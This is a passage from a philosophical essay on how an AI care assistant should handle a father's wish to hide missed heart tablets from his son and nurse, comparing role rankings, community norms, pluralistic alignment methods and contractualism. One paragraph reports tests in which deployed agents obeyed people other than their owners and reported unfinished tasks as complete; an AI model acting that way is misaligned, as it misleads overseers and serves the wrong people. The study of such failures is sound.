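Suppose the maker of the care assistant builds it on one of these companies' models. The maker is then the developer or operator, and the father is a user. The son pays the bill, but neither company ranks people by payment. The nurse only reads the log. If the assistant comes across an email from her requesting a list of missed doses, both companies would have it treat the request as information, not an order.

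If the maker has asked only for emergency alerts, the father's request for silence on an ordinary day conflicts with no higher-ranking instruction, so the assistant honours it under both schemes. If the maker has also required a complete log, that requirement takes precedence under both, because a developer or operator outranks a user on such matters. The assistant should then tell the father that it can't keep the missed dose out of the log. This follows directly from Anthropic's rule about telling users what Claude cannot do and from OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency, which covers what the model does.

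The schemes differ more when the son also speaks to the assistant. In the 2025 Model Spec, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. OpenAI evidently wrote this rule for a single user who changes his mind or moves on. But suppose a father and son share one conversation on one device. If the father says "tell no one" and the son then says "tell me", the son prevails under a literal reading because he spoke last. Other parts of the Spec, such as its commitment to privacy, might well prevent that. Anthropic directly addresses conversations with several users. An operator can tell Claude which users have authority over which matters, as in a large organisation, so the father could control what happens to the things he confides while the son controls the subscription. A developer using OpenAI's models could write a similar instruction.

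Under either ranking, the maker decides who controls the father's secrets. Neither ranking covers what a good home-care assistant owes him, beyond a minimum that applies to all users.

### Who writes the role

Roles may favor the people who write them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the documents, the maker writes the instructions beneath them, and the father is subject to the result. OpenAI's point about market competition gives him little protection, because the son is the customer, and a maker that reports everything to paying relatives might do very well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single AI serving everybody's combined preferences would probably end in a tyranny of its creators' values. The same objection applies to a role that the creators write on their own.

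Their remedy is negotiation among everyone affected. Present practice falls well short of that. OpenAI invites public comment on its Spec, as Infobae reports, but a company can ignore the comments it receives. Baum and colleagues argue that real contestation requires more than a system whose conduct people can inspect. Institutions must also recognise the standing of the affected parties, and those parties need the resources to object. Baum and colleagues also note that a supervisor may be passing on constraints from an employer or a funder.

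Criticizing a role requires a standard from outside it. Luban's chain ends with the good that an institution does, which can't be judged by consulting the role. The published rankings also depend on outside standards, since OpenAI's root rules and Anthropic's protections for users hold in every role the model takes on. In practice, the role view therefore includes a minimum set of universal norms. These norms protect the father from abuse, but an AI in a bad role can still treat him poorly in ways those norms don't prohibit.

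### New roles and double roles

Nurses can learn what their role requires from training, professional bodies and a long record of hard cases. An AI home-care assistant has none of these, so what it should do about the tablets depends on which older role it most resembles. A nurse would log the dose, a live-in companion might keep the secret, and an electronic pill dispenser would record everything automatically without anyone considering it a betrayal. OpenAI's instruction to follow relevant professional norms helps only once someone has decided which profession is relevant.

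Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they cannot give a definitive list of norms for general-purpose assistants and that society will have to decide. Written guidance can speed this up, but only if it covers the cases that people find difficult. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle hard cases. Baum and colleagues explain why gaps in written guidance matter more for an AI than for a new human employee. An employee picks up unwritten expectations through professional training and office life, and a manager can check her understanding in conversation. A supervisor can't count on either with an AI agent and so has to write the expectations down.

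Even if every role had settled norms, some difficulties would remain because one system can hold two roles. The assistant is both the father's confidant and the nurse's record-keeper. People have long handled such conflicts by refusing the second job or handing a case to a colleague, just as a lawyer does not represent both sides. The maker could likewise install separate systems, one that talks to the father and one that reports to the nurse. This would only work if the first could not pass information to the second, and a care service that divides its information this way may miss a medically important pattern. Ranking the principals is a quicker way to decide whose instruction prevails, but the roles still conflict, because even if the nurse's instruction wins, the father has confided in something he took for a companion.

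### Showing the conflict to the person in charge

Baum and colleagues respond by making conflicts visible to the agent's supervisor. Before the agent starts work, the supervisor writes a *normative agenda* that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. After the agent has worked within this agenda, she inspects what it did, revises the agenda, and repeats the process.

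The inspection matters because the supervisor often does not know what she is committed to. The AI secretary declines a week's worth of meeting requests, each for a sensible reason, but most of them came from students, whose requests arrive at short notice. Looking at the whole week, she sees that she cared about mentorship more than her instructions suggested. Her role can also conflict with her private morality. If she holds a stricter standard of confidentiality than her institution requires, she has to choose which standard the secretary follows, and she may not notice this choice until she sees that the secretary has been forwarding unpublished manuscripts.

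OpenAI's latest revision applies the same idea on a small scale. Infobae reports that a model helping someone compare job offers is allowed to rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

The argument handles unsettled roles well, since repeated inspection builds up norms that don't yet exist. It also keeps a person accountable. Baum and colleagues hold that the supervisor must answer for harm that falls within her role even if she did nothing wrong, though that alone does not make her blameworthy. Their case is philosophical, and the evidence they cite from current systems is discouraging. In a live adversarial test of deployed agents, Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people who were not the agent's owner and reporting unfinished tasks as complete. If an agent misreports its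 work, its supervisor may inspect a record that hides the conflict. Baum and colleagues accept that high-risk deployment should therefore wait until the systems can meet the conditions they set.

They also restrict the account to a single supervisor and leave deployments with several for later work. The care assistant example shows why that restriction is serious. If the son is the person in charge, the assistant would reveal the secret just by asking him how to resolve the conflict between his father's wish for privacy and his own wish to know. Reporting to the nurse instead would keep the missed dose from the son, but it would still be recorded in the log. The maker could avoid this by asking the father, the son and the nurse together who should learn of a missed dose when it installs the assistant, before there is one to hide.

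## The case for norms that follow the community or the setting

A family may have a long-standing practice about who is told about whose health. The father's own parents may have told their children about every illness, or kept such things to themselves. Nobody wrote the practice down, and the care assistant's maker doesn't know about it. Defenders of community-based norms think the assistant should find out what the people around it treat as acceptable and act accordingly, handling the missed tablets as this household or its wider community already handles such matters.

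### How a group makes conduct appropriate

Joel Leibo and colleagues developed a detailed version of this view, the appropriateness framework, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, and defended it again in the 2025 essay *Societal and technological progress*. They start from sanctions, which are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, from a nod to a fine. When a large group of strangers habitually approves of some behaviour, or disapproves of its opposite, that behaviour is a norm for them. A norm can be explicit, like a law or a proverb, or implicit, like the distance people keep when they talk, which members recognise but could not state precisely. Some norms are arbitrary. People copy patterns of disapproval from precedent, so a group may punish a harmless breach of a dress norm as firmly as a breach that endangers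 cooperation.

Norms work differently among family and friends than among strangers. What is appropriate between two brothers depends on their history, and either can change it by his own conduct, whereas one person can't change how strangers should treat each other. A household can therefore have its own practice about the tablets even if outsiders frown on it. Leibo and colleagues concentrate on AI tools that deal with people as strangers do, such as a help desk, and leave aside the practicalities of companion systems, which build up a personal history with one user. A care assistant that keeps an old man company is partly a companion, so their framework is least developed for the kind of relationship in which this dispute arises.

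### Giving up on a single objective for humanity

Alignment researchers often assume that people who disagree about values would agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. Leibo and colleagues call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their prime example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more. They compare dropping the axiom to replacing Euclid's parallel postulate, which gives a different but consistent geometry that suits curved surfaces. The result is a different theory of AI safety, in which disagreement lasts and the task is to stop it from becoming destructive.

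On this theory, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. The loser of a lawsuit pays because he accepts the court's procedure or because the state would make him pay, whether or not he shares the judge's values. An AI system therefore has to behave in ways that let people with different goals live together, including the people who lose a particular decision, but it doesn't have to discover a goal that everyone secretly shares.

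The comparison with geometry shows at most that the theory is coherent. To show that it fits the world, Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persisted even when people had more education, information and time to think. That evidence concerns people under ordinary conditions, so it can't refute a claim about ideal conditions. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so the proposal also depends less on convergence than the criticism suggests.

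Leibo and colleagues take a further argument from the political theorist Michael Walzer, and it is harder to answer. People grow up inside a "thick" morality, full of local detail about honour, hospitality or piety. Philosophers then look for a "thin" morality that every culture could share. But people feel a breach of their culture's local rules as strongly as a breach of the shared ones, and can't easily tell which is which. Anyone who writes down humanity's common wishes will therefore probably include some local customs without noticing. The son, for example, may sincerely believe that decent people everywhere tell their children when they are ill. If Walzer is right, the thin morality is hard to identify, but it may still exist.

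Agreement on a general word can also hide disagreement about how to apply it. Leibo and colleagues mention a study in which many groups wanted chatbots to put factuality first. They presume that the same groups would have disagreed about what the facts are, such as who won the 2020 American presidential election.

### Building AI for many settings

The 2025 essay proposes four design principles. AI systems should have detailed information about where and with whom they are working. Communities should be able to customise the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release. Finally, many overlapping bodies, from individual users and app developers to regulators, should share authority over the systems, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

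One model could serve many settings. Suppose a phone has a blue icon for technical support and a red icon for comedy writing, both running the same model. Someone who taps the red icon accepts some crude humour that would be out of place behind the blue one. The company that trained the model would keep basic safeguards in every copy, and developers would adjust the rest for their users. Leibo and colleagues think chatbots often sound like corporate helplines because they follow a single standard in all settings, and a model that doesn't know its audience has to suit the least forgiving one.

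Leibo and colleagues endorse Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which gives more guidance about the tablets than an icon does. On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways appropriate to its context. A patient's remark to a nurse may properly reach his doctor but not his employer. In the household, the right flow would depend on the setting in which the assistant learned about the missed dose and where such information normally goes from there. The nurse should hear about the dose if the family regards the assistant as part of the medical service, but probably not if they regard it as company for the father.

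Norms that vary with the setting don't necessarily vary with the viewpoint. "Do what this household treats as acceptable" is the same instruction whoever is speaking, if the household has one practice. The instruction depends on viewpoint when people disagree about which group's practice applies. For example, a father may look to his village, his son to the city where he works, and a nurse to her clinic.

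### Normative competence

An assistant can follow a group's norms only if it can find out what they are, a skill known as normative competence. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and policy and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, discusses this skill in *Community Perspective*, an interview published by AI2050, the research initiative that supports her work. She objects to treating values as fixed facts that developers can put into a machine. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she says, meaning that a group settles into its values through its members' dealings with one another, and that those values can shift.

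Hadfield gives the example of a passenger on a bus to work who notices who gives up a seat and how people respond to bad language, which keeps his sense of the rules up to date. Chatbots that answer a question or write a summary usually get no such information. A competent system would also need a way to get advice when it was unsure. It might consult a specialised model or assemble what Hadfield calls "a little jury", much as an employee asks a colleague to check a delicate email. She doubts that developers can add this ability at the end of training.

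Her research suggests why copying behaviour or labelling facts isn't enough. In one experiment, some people said whether a pictured outfit had short sleeves, while others said whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to say an outfit broke the rule than to say it had short sleeves. A machine that learned from the factual answers and then applied the rule would therefore be stricter than people are.

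Hadfield and her collaborators have also studied the Turkana of Kenya, who take disputes to their elders. They asked people whether they would help a theft victim collect three goats that the elders had awarded him. Respondents felt less obliged to help if the elders had not announced their meeting in all the villages, as custom requires. A system that learned only what the elders decide would miss the conditions that affect whether people feel obliged to help enforce a decision. The team was still analysing these data at the time of the AI2050 interview, which describes no working system with the abilities Hadfield wants.

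### Moderators and reclaimed slurs

*Full-Stack Alignment* illustrates the lack of normative competence with AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs to the letter. Members of a minority sometimes reclaim an insult by using it among themselves to affirm their identity, and the moderators ban them for it. The example is schematic, but Leibo and colleagues cite evidence of similar errors. Dias Oliva and colleagues found that software often gave drag queens' posts high toxicity scores because of words the community used playfully or ironically. Resende and colleagues found that both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Since human moderators make this mistake too, improving the software's command of language may not fix it.

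*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests two lines of research. In one, an agent looks for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain, such as a roomful of people keeping quiet when most would like to talk, and infers a norm. In the other, it imagines the affected people bargaining over a rule and considers what they would agree to.

The first approach fits the community view, but the second goes beyond it. A forum of bigots also reliably approves of members who use slurs. A moderator that followed each forum's norms would permit the word in both places. To treat the forums differently, it must consider whether the practice can be justified to the people the word insults, who may not belong to the forum.

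### Three forms of pluralism in a single model

Some researchers want one model to serve people with differing values, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024, which Leibo and colleagues summarise. An *Overton* model gives an answer that covers the range of acceptable views. A *steerable* model answers from whatever viewpoint someone selects. A *distributional* model gives varying answers that together match the spread of opinion in a particular population.

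Suppose people ask a model whether a carer should tell a grown son that his father has skipped his heart tablets, and that in the father's country 55% of people say no, 30% say only in an emergency, and 15% say yes. An Overton answer would set out all three positions and explain that some people put the father's privacy first, some make an exception for danger, and some think families should share such burdens. A steerable model would say yes if asked to reason from family duty and no if asked to reason from personal independence. A distributional model would give each asker only one answer, saying no to about 55 in every hundred, "only in an emergency" to 30, and yes to 15.

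An Overton answer helps a person who has to decide, steering helps with personalisation, and a distributional model can stand in for survey respondents in social research. But the care assistant must either tell the son or keep quiet, and none of these forms settles which it should do. With steering, someone still has to choose the viewpoint. A distributional assistant would report an ordinary missed dose in 15 of every 100 households, chosen at random.

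Leibo and colleagues instead object that this research concentrates on making a single AI represent everybody. They would prefer many AIs under different authorities, so that people could choose one that suited them.

### What value steering achieves

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sorensen's group and others for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback often pulls models towards one averaged set of preferences. This training is a common part of instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, and it does little to make a model give a minority's answer 15 times in a hundred.

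Researchers often measure this mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon distance. They average the two distributions, calculate how far each diverges from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the tablets example, a model that always said no would give the most popular answer every time, yet its distance from public opinion would be about 0.52.

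Zheng and colleagues try to widen the range without retraining the model. They collected 31 values from several traditions, including Schwartz's ten basic values, utilitarianism, Ubuntu, Confucianism, honour and karma. For each value, a language model writes pairs of responses to the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other opposing it. The researchers then compare the model's internal activations on the two sets to compute a direction *v* that represents the value.

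For each question, a separate model selects the six most relevant values. VISPA then steers a model towards each value by adding λ*v* to its activations *h*, where λ sets the strength, to produce comments that each lean towards one value. A main model summarises the comments for an Overton answer, works from the relevant comment for a steerable answer, and pools the answer probabilities for a distributional answer.

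Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA with seven main models on VITAL, a benchmark of health questions. For Overton answers, they measured the share of relevant values that a response covered. VISPA raised coverage from 20.8% with simple prompting to 35.9% for LLaMA2-7B, and from 26.7% to 39.1% for ChatGPT. Ethos, a rival method in which the model plays different personas, did better on both Qwen2.5 models, scoring 44.3% against VISPA's 36.5% on the smaller one. No method covered half of the relevant values with any model.

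On a set of more general questions, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model, VISPA and Ethos were almost level on coverage, at 30.3% and 30.0%. They were also close on steering, with VISPA reflecting the requested viewpoint 37.3% of the time and Ethos 37.7%, so someone who asked either method for a particular community's view would usually not get it, at least by this measure. VISPA came much closer to the distribution of human answers, with a distance of 0.23 against 0.38 for Ethos. Steering activations therefore seems most useful for matching a population.

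In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared anonymised responses to 100 scenarios and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. They judged VISPA the winner more often than its rivals, but recorded more ties than GPT-4o did on the same task. All the material was in English, and newer models may respond differently. The pool of values also illustrates Walzer's concern. Many cultures could use labels like benevolence and tradition, but if you knew how strongly a household held those values, you still wouldn't know who in it hears about a missed tablet.

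### Why this need not be moral relativism

Leibo and colleagues anticipate the charge of relativism and answer, "This is not relativism; it's pragmatism in the face of value pluralism." Their proposal concerns what an AI should do, not what makes a moral claim true. Gilbert Harman, who defended moral relativism in the 1970s, held that saying someone morally ought to do something makes sense only in relation to an implicit agreement among people. David Wong defends a more restrictive version, in which more than one morality can be true but human nature and the need for cooperation rule many out.

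Some familiar objections to relativism don't apply to the practical case for having an AI follow community norms. If moral truth were whatever a society accepts, an early opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society would have been wrong by definition. Harman and Wong can soften this result, since a reformer may appeal to other commitments her society already holds, but they still have to explain it. A defender of community norms for AI can say that slavery was always wrong and still not want a company's chatbot to decide for itself which present customs are wrong. Relativism also makes it hard to explain why the father and son seem to contradict each other if each speaks truly by his own standards. On the practical view, one of them may be mistaken, but the assistant should still follow the family's practice.

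The essay itself blurs this separation. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Richard Rorty, describe morality as a human construction that doesn't reflect any deeper reality, and they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion. They deny that "anything goes" and support condemning war crimes, but they defend such principles as ways of protecting coexistence, not as timeless truths. A reader can adopt their design principles without this philosophy, but someone who accepts both has less basis for saying that a peaceful and stable community is treating its members wrongly.

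### Norms that harm some members

Following a community's norms can hurt people within it. Leibo and colleagues cite work by Babcock and colleagues showing that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. An AI scheduler that learned a university department's habits from approval and disapproval would learn to ask the women first. It would receive few complaints, because people rarely complain about what they regard as normal. Women who resented this but kept quiet would not affect what it learned.

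Harman's relativism helps explain how such norms arise. He thought of morality as a kind of bargain between people with unequal power. In his view, this is why most people consider harming someone worse than refusing to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, while the rich and strong gain much less from a duty to give aid. But a relativist who stops there can't easily condemn an unequal bargain that everybody has accepted. Wong can reject a norm that destroys cooperation, but this may not rule out a norm that overloads the women in a department, since the department may still cooperate smoothly.

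Defenders of the practical view reply first that communities customise their systems only within outside limits. For example, the law and the model provider's safeguards could bar the scheduler from allocating work by sex. This is a good reply, but it relies on norms that the community didn't choose, much like the minimum protections that universalists want. It also doesn't settle what the limits should be. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say there is no single answer to whether the provider should stop this, because it depends on circumstances and the law.

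They also hope that people will leave communities that treat them badly, so that competition for members will improve the norms. They concede that close ties may make leaving too difficult. A frail man who depends on his son can't easily move to a household with better rules.

A third reply is that norms change, and systems that keep learning will change with them. But change often starts when someone deliberately breaks a norm, as Rosa Parks did, and puts up with the disapproval. Machines that reliably applied the old norm could make this kind of change harder. Leibo and colleagues suggest that companion systems might mildly rebuke users who violate the wider society's norms, to discourage extremism, but such rebukes could also discourage reformers.

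Hadfield's findings offer dissenters some protection, because a competent system would detect when leaders ignored their own procedures. An assistant among people like the Turkana would have grounds not to enforce a ruling from an unannounced meeting. But a properly announced ruling can still be cruel, and judging it cruel requires a standard from outside the procedure.

### People who belong to several communities

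Most people belong to more than one group. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who is both a Christian and a member of a communist party, and note that different situations make different identities more prominent. The situation therefore often determines which norms apply. An assistant helping to plan a church service can follow the church's customs, even if the organiser is also a party member.

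Following the norms of the community or the setting doesn't settle cases in which one act falls under several sets of norms. Suppose an AI assistant must decide whether to tell a son about his father's illness. The custom of the father's village may make the illness the whole family's business, while his clinic's norms make it confidential. His old workmates may think a grown man's tablets are nobody's concern but his own.

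Under the framework's rule for personal customisation, a group's norms take over once an individual's AI deals with other people. A man may set his own assistant to use offensive language in private, but that doesn't permit it to speak that way to his neighbours. The rule is sensible as long as the people concerned belong to one group.

When the people involved belong to several communities, Leibo and colleagues look to courts, legislatures and negotiation. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They think a society must often find ways to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. Courts and legislatures can do that over years, but the care assistant needs an answer by the son's next telephone call.

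Leibo and colleagues also mention Walzer's hypothesis that people with more complex identities find common ground more easily. If he is right, the father's mixed loyalties may help him understand both his son and the nurse. That would be a reason to encourage people to join many groups, but the assistant would still need another way to decide which group's norms to apply.

For a relativist, the same difficulty is a question about truth, since telling the son could be right by the standards of one of the father's communities and wrong by those of another. Harman's approach suggests asking which agreement the father has accepted. The practical view can likewise let him say which community's customs should govern his own affairs. That would be enough if the decision affected only him, but the son and the nurse never agreed to live by his choice. A rule for all three would therefore need reasons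 that each could accept.

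## The case for norms that every affected party could accept

On the fourth view, the assistant should consider missed doses from every affected person's viewpoint and then follow one rule that its maker could justify to all of them. That rule need not come from the father's village, the son's city or the nurse's clinic. Everyone's viewpoint counts when people choose the rule, but the assistant then applies it the same way whoever is speaking.

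### Fair principles in place of the true morality

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about how to live, a condition he called *reasonable pluralism*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the idea to AI. Gabriel doubts that anyone has found the true moral theory, because the leading Western theories all have implausible implications in some cases or leave too much undecided. Even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical" and concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs regard as fair.

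One of his routes to such principles is the overlapping consensus that also supports a minimal set of universal norms. All four parties could accept that the assistant must call an ambulance if the father collapses, each for a different reason. The father wants to live, the son loves him, the nurse has a professional duty, and the maker fears a lawsuit.

Gabriel looks for a global consensus in human rights and in published codes of AI ethics. He reports that Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of these codes and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the codes differed on what these principles meant and whom they applied to. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel therefore thinks it may be premature to speak of a consensus.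 Everyone in the household would accept a code that lists both privacy and safety, but it would not settle what the assistant should do.

His second route is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. Gabriel expects them to require that AI be safe and to prohibit actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would also want opportunities for humans to control AI and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. They would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a public system.

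Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be the father, the son or the nurse, would hesitate to choose either total secrecy or total disclosure. The veil is less useful for choosing among the options in between, because it also hides how much she cares about privacy compared with safety. It is therefore hard to see how she could settle the quarrel over the log. Gabriel also considers a third route, combining people's views by voting or similar methods.

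### Treating claims fairly

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two common targets for alignment: human intentions, and the aim that a system be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several parties. The father intends the assistant to keep quiet and the son intends it to speak, and either course may harm somebody. Gabriel and Keeling also think both targets rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it influences. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. These principles can vary with context, so a home-care assistant and a school tutor could have different ones.

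Moral philosophers generally use *claim* to mean something that others owe to a particular person. Discretion would sell more assistants, which gives the maker a reason to offer it, but nobody has a claim to those sales. The father may have a claim that the assistant keep what he confides. If AI developers owe a justification to everyone their systems influence, then people who never instruct the assistant, such as the nurse, can hold claims too. How far that group extends is a separate question.

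*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, adopts the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, so weaker claims still count. Suppose the nurse's claim to a complete log is stronger than the father's claim to keep a missed dose out of it. He might still be entitled to advance warning, and to a log that his son can't read. The talk also defends using randomness in algorithmic decisions. A lottery can suit a scarce good such as a hospital bed, but it wouldn't suit the father, who wants to know beforehand whether his secret is safe.

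### A rule that nobody could reasonably reject

To decide how strong competing claims are, contractualists often use a test devised by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and restated in his *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025). An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could be reasonably rejected by someone who also wants principles that others could not reasonably reject. The parties don't have to agree on anything, even hypothetically, and Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that they do.

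He allows only *personal reasons* for rejecting a principle, meaning reasons based on how living under it would affect someone's life. These can concern the principle's general effects as well as what happens on one occasion. For example, people want to be confident that others won't read their messages, even if nobody is reading them today.

Each person must also weigh everyone else's reasons. Scanlon contrasts this with the view of Gerald Gaus, who holds that a principle must be justifiable to each person by that person's own standards. On Gaus's view, a single person who thinks some people don't deserve help can block a duty to help them.

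Scanlon's treatment of promises applies to the father's secret. People should normally keep their assurances, but someone in serious need could reasonably reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. People could also reasonably reject a principle that released the promiser whenever a third party would gain more, because it would make assurances meaningless. So if the assistant has promised the father silence, his son's curiosity doesn't justify breaking that promise, though a collapse would. Scanlon doesn't think anyone can say in the abstract exactly how serious the need must be.

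### The complaints about the tablets

Suppose the father is mentally competent, the assistant has not yet promised him anything, and every candidate rule allows the assistant to call for help in an emergency. The main complaints might then be as follows.

| Rule for an ordinary missed dose | Father | Son | Nurse | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the log if the father asks | May receive the wrong treatment | Learns nothing until there is an emergency | Bases decisions on a misleading record | May take the blame for harm |
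| Tell both the son and the nurse | Loses control over what his family knows | None | Her patient may stop confiding in the assistant | Must handle many alerts |
| Log it for the nurse, warn the father beforehand, and tell the son only if the father agrees | The nurse learns something he wanted to hide | Worries without knowing | None | Must maintain a reliable log |

The nurse has the strongest complaint against the first rule. She may conclude that the tablets aren't working and ask the doctor for a higher dose, when the father hasn't been taking them. He has a similar reason to reject the rule, since he would suffer the consequences.

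Under the second rule, the father has the strongest complaint. He could not talk privately with the assistant about his health, and his son can ask him directly or visit. The son's worry is real, but the assistant will call for help in an emergency.

The third rule also leaves the father with a complaint, but a weaker one, because the nurse needs the information for his care, has a duty to keep it confidential, and learns nothing without his knowledge. By this comparison, the third rule is the best option. The assistant follows it whether the father, the son or the nurse is speaking, even though the father would have preferred silence and the son a message. The ranking depends on judgments about how much each burden matters, and a reader who thinks a competent man's medicine is entirely his own business may order the complaints differently.

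Comparing only the strongest complaints is also a simplification that Scanlon now rejects. He used to weigh a person's objection against the single strongest reason on the other side, which made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers rather than one, because each of the six has the same reason to want rescue. He now holds that a person who objects to a principle must take account of everyone's opposing reasons. Reasons of equal importance balance each other, and the larger group has some reasons left over. In the household, this strengthens the case for the log, because the son also benefits if the nurse can treat his father properly.

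Adding up reasons could hurt the father if millions of customers would each save a little money under a harsher rule. Scanlon replies that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. In one of his examples, a company must interrupt a televised match to relieve a technician's great pain, and the viewers' enjoyment doesn't count against doing so however many are watching. He has no general account of relevance, which he accepts is broadly a moral question.

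### Approximating agreement when reasoning is costly

An assistant can't deliberate at length each time someone leaves a tablet in its box. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, and put in more effort only when the case warrants it. Having the affected people negotiate takes the most effort. *Virtual bargaining*, in which the system models each person's interests and simulates a negotiation, takes less. Applying a stored rule from earlier bargaining takes the least.

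For a routine missed dose, the assistant would apply the log rule. But the rule assumes that the nurse will not tell the son what she reads. If the new nurse is the son's wife, the assistant should recognise that the rule no longer fits and either reason through the case or ask.

Levine and colleagues offer a formula for choosing a method. They multiply together each party's gain from an arrangement compared with having no cooperation. The system should pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. For two people, gains of 6 and 2 give a product of 12, while gains of 4 and 4 give 16, so the formula favours balanced gains when the total is the same. Asking someone a question is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than the penalty for asking.

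This differs from Scanlon's test in how it treats weaker parties. Suppose the father and son can share 10 units of benefit from an arrangement. If neither would get anything without a deal, the product is largest when each gets 5. If the son would still get 4 without a deal, because he has other ways to hear about his father, the product is largest when the father gets 3 and the son gets 7. The father does worse only because he has nothing to fall back on. Under Scanlon's test, he could object to a rule that gives him less because he depends on the deal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their formula pursues mutual benefit and that other contractualists have other aims. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying the proposal to centre on impartial deliberation.

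Levine and colleagues also tested the idea on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain gave the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. In one scenario, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. Prompting the models to follow rules used little computation but often gave the wrong answer on hard cases. Prompting them to simulate a bargain was nearly always accurate but used the most computation. Prompting them to choose a method before answering fell in between, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

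The researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, based on the ideal agreement that a simulated bargain is meant to find. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could carry out the method, but they are weak evidence that the real collaborator would have consented.

### Whether "reasonable" favours one viewpoint

Critics suspect that people call an objection reasonable when they already share it. Scanlon answers that reasonableness, in the ordinary sense, means having sufficient reason for something given a specified set of considerations. For example, we can call someone unreasonable for ignoring clear evidence, and this is not a moral accusation. Scanlon concedes that his theory has moral content, which comes from deciding which reasons count and from giving similar reasons equal weight.

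That decision affects the son, who can complain that he worries or that he could help if he knew. He can't reject the log rule just because he believes that decent families have no secrets, since that is a moral conviction and not an effect on his life. People who regard family duty as sacred may see this as a modern liberal viewpoint presented as neutral. They have a point, because contractualism treats people impartially but isn't neutral between all moral outlooks.

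Admitting every conviction would be worse, though, because it would give the most intolerant person a veto, as in Gaus's version. Gabriel answers that people can keep their beliefs, because they need only agree on principles for a particular subject. The son can still believe that his father ought to tell him. This answer is reasonable for a quarrel about tablets, but it will satisfy the son less if he thinks the assistant is helping his father do wrong.

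### When several rules pass

A close rival to the log rule would let the father withhold an entry, provided that the log shows a gap. The nurse would know not to rely on the record for that day and could ask him about it. He would keep more control, and her complaint would be much weaker unless his treatment depends on an exact record. It isn't clear that anyone could reasonably reject either rule. Scanlon accepts that facts about reasons may not settle every moral question.

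If the assistant could switch between the two rules to please whoever was speaking, its norms would again depend on the speaker's viewpoint. Scanlon's discussion of privacy suggests how to prevent this. People need some convention to protect their privacy, and several could work. When one is widely accepted and is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong to violate it. Custom can therefore be used to choose a rule, but only from among those that pass the test. When people need a convention and have none, Scanlon thinks they should openly help to establish a good one, not just follow it quietly. This gives the maker a further reason to settle the rule with the household at installation, and not simply programme one that it could defend if asked.

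People who agree on a rule must still decide how to apply it, for example whether a tablet taken three hours late counts as missed. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle their own application. He points to findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in much of the preference data used to train models. Levine and colleagues would have the system interpret a rule by the agreement it stands for. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" may permit an ordinary car carrying medical staff. By the same reasoning, a late tablet belongs in the log if the delay could affect treatment. Razeghi adds that many judgments about how to apply a principle appear only in the answers a system gives in use, so an audit based on other text can miss them.

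### People who are not in the room

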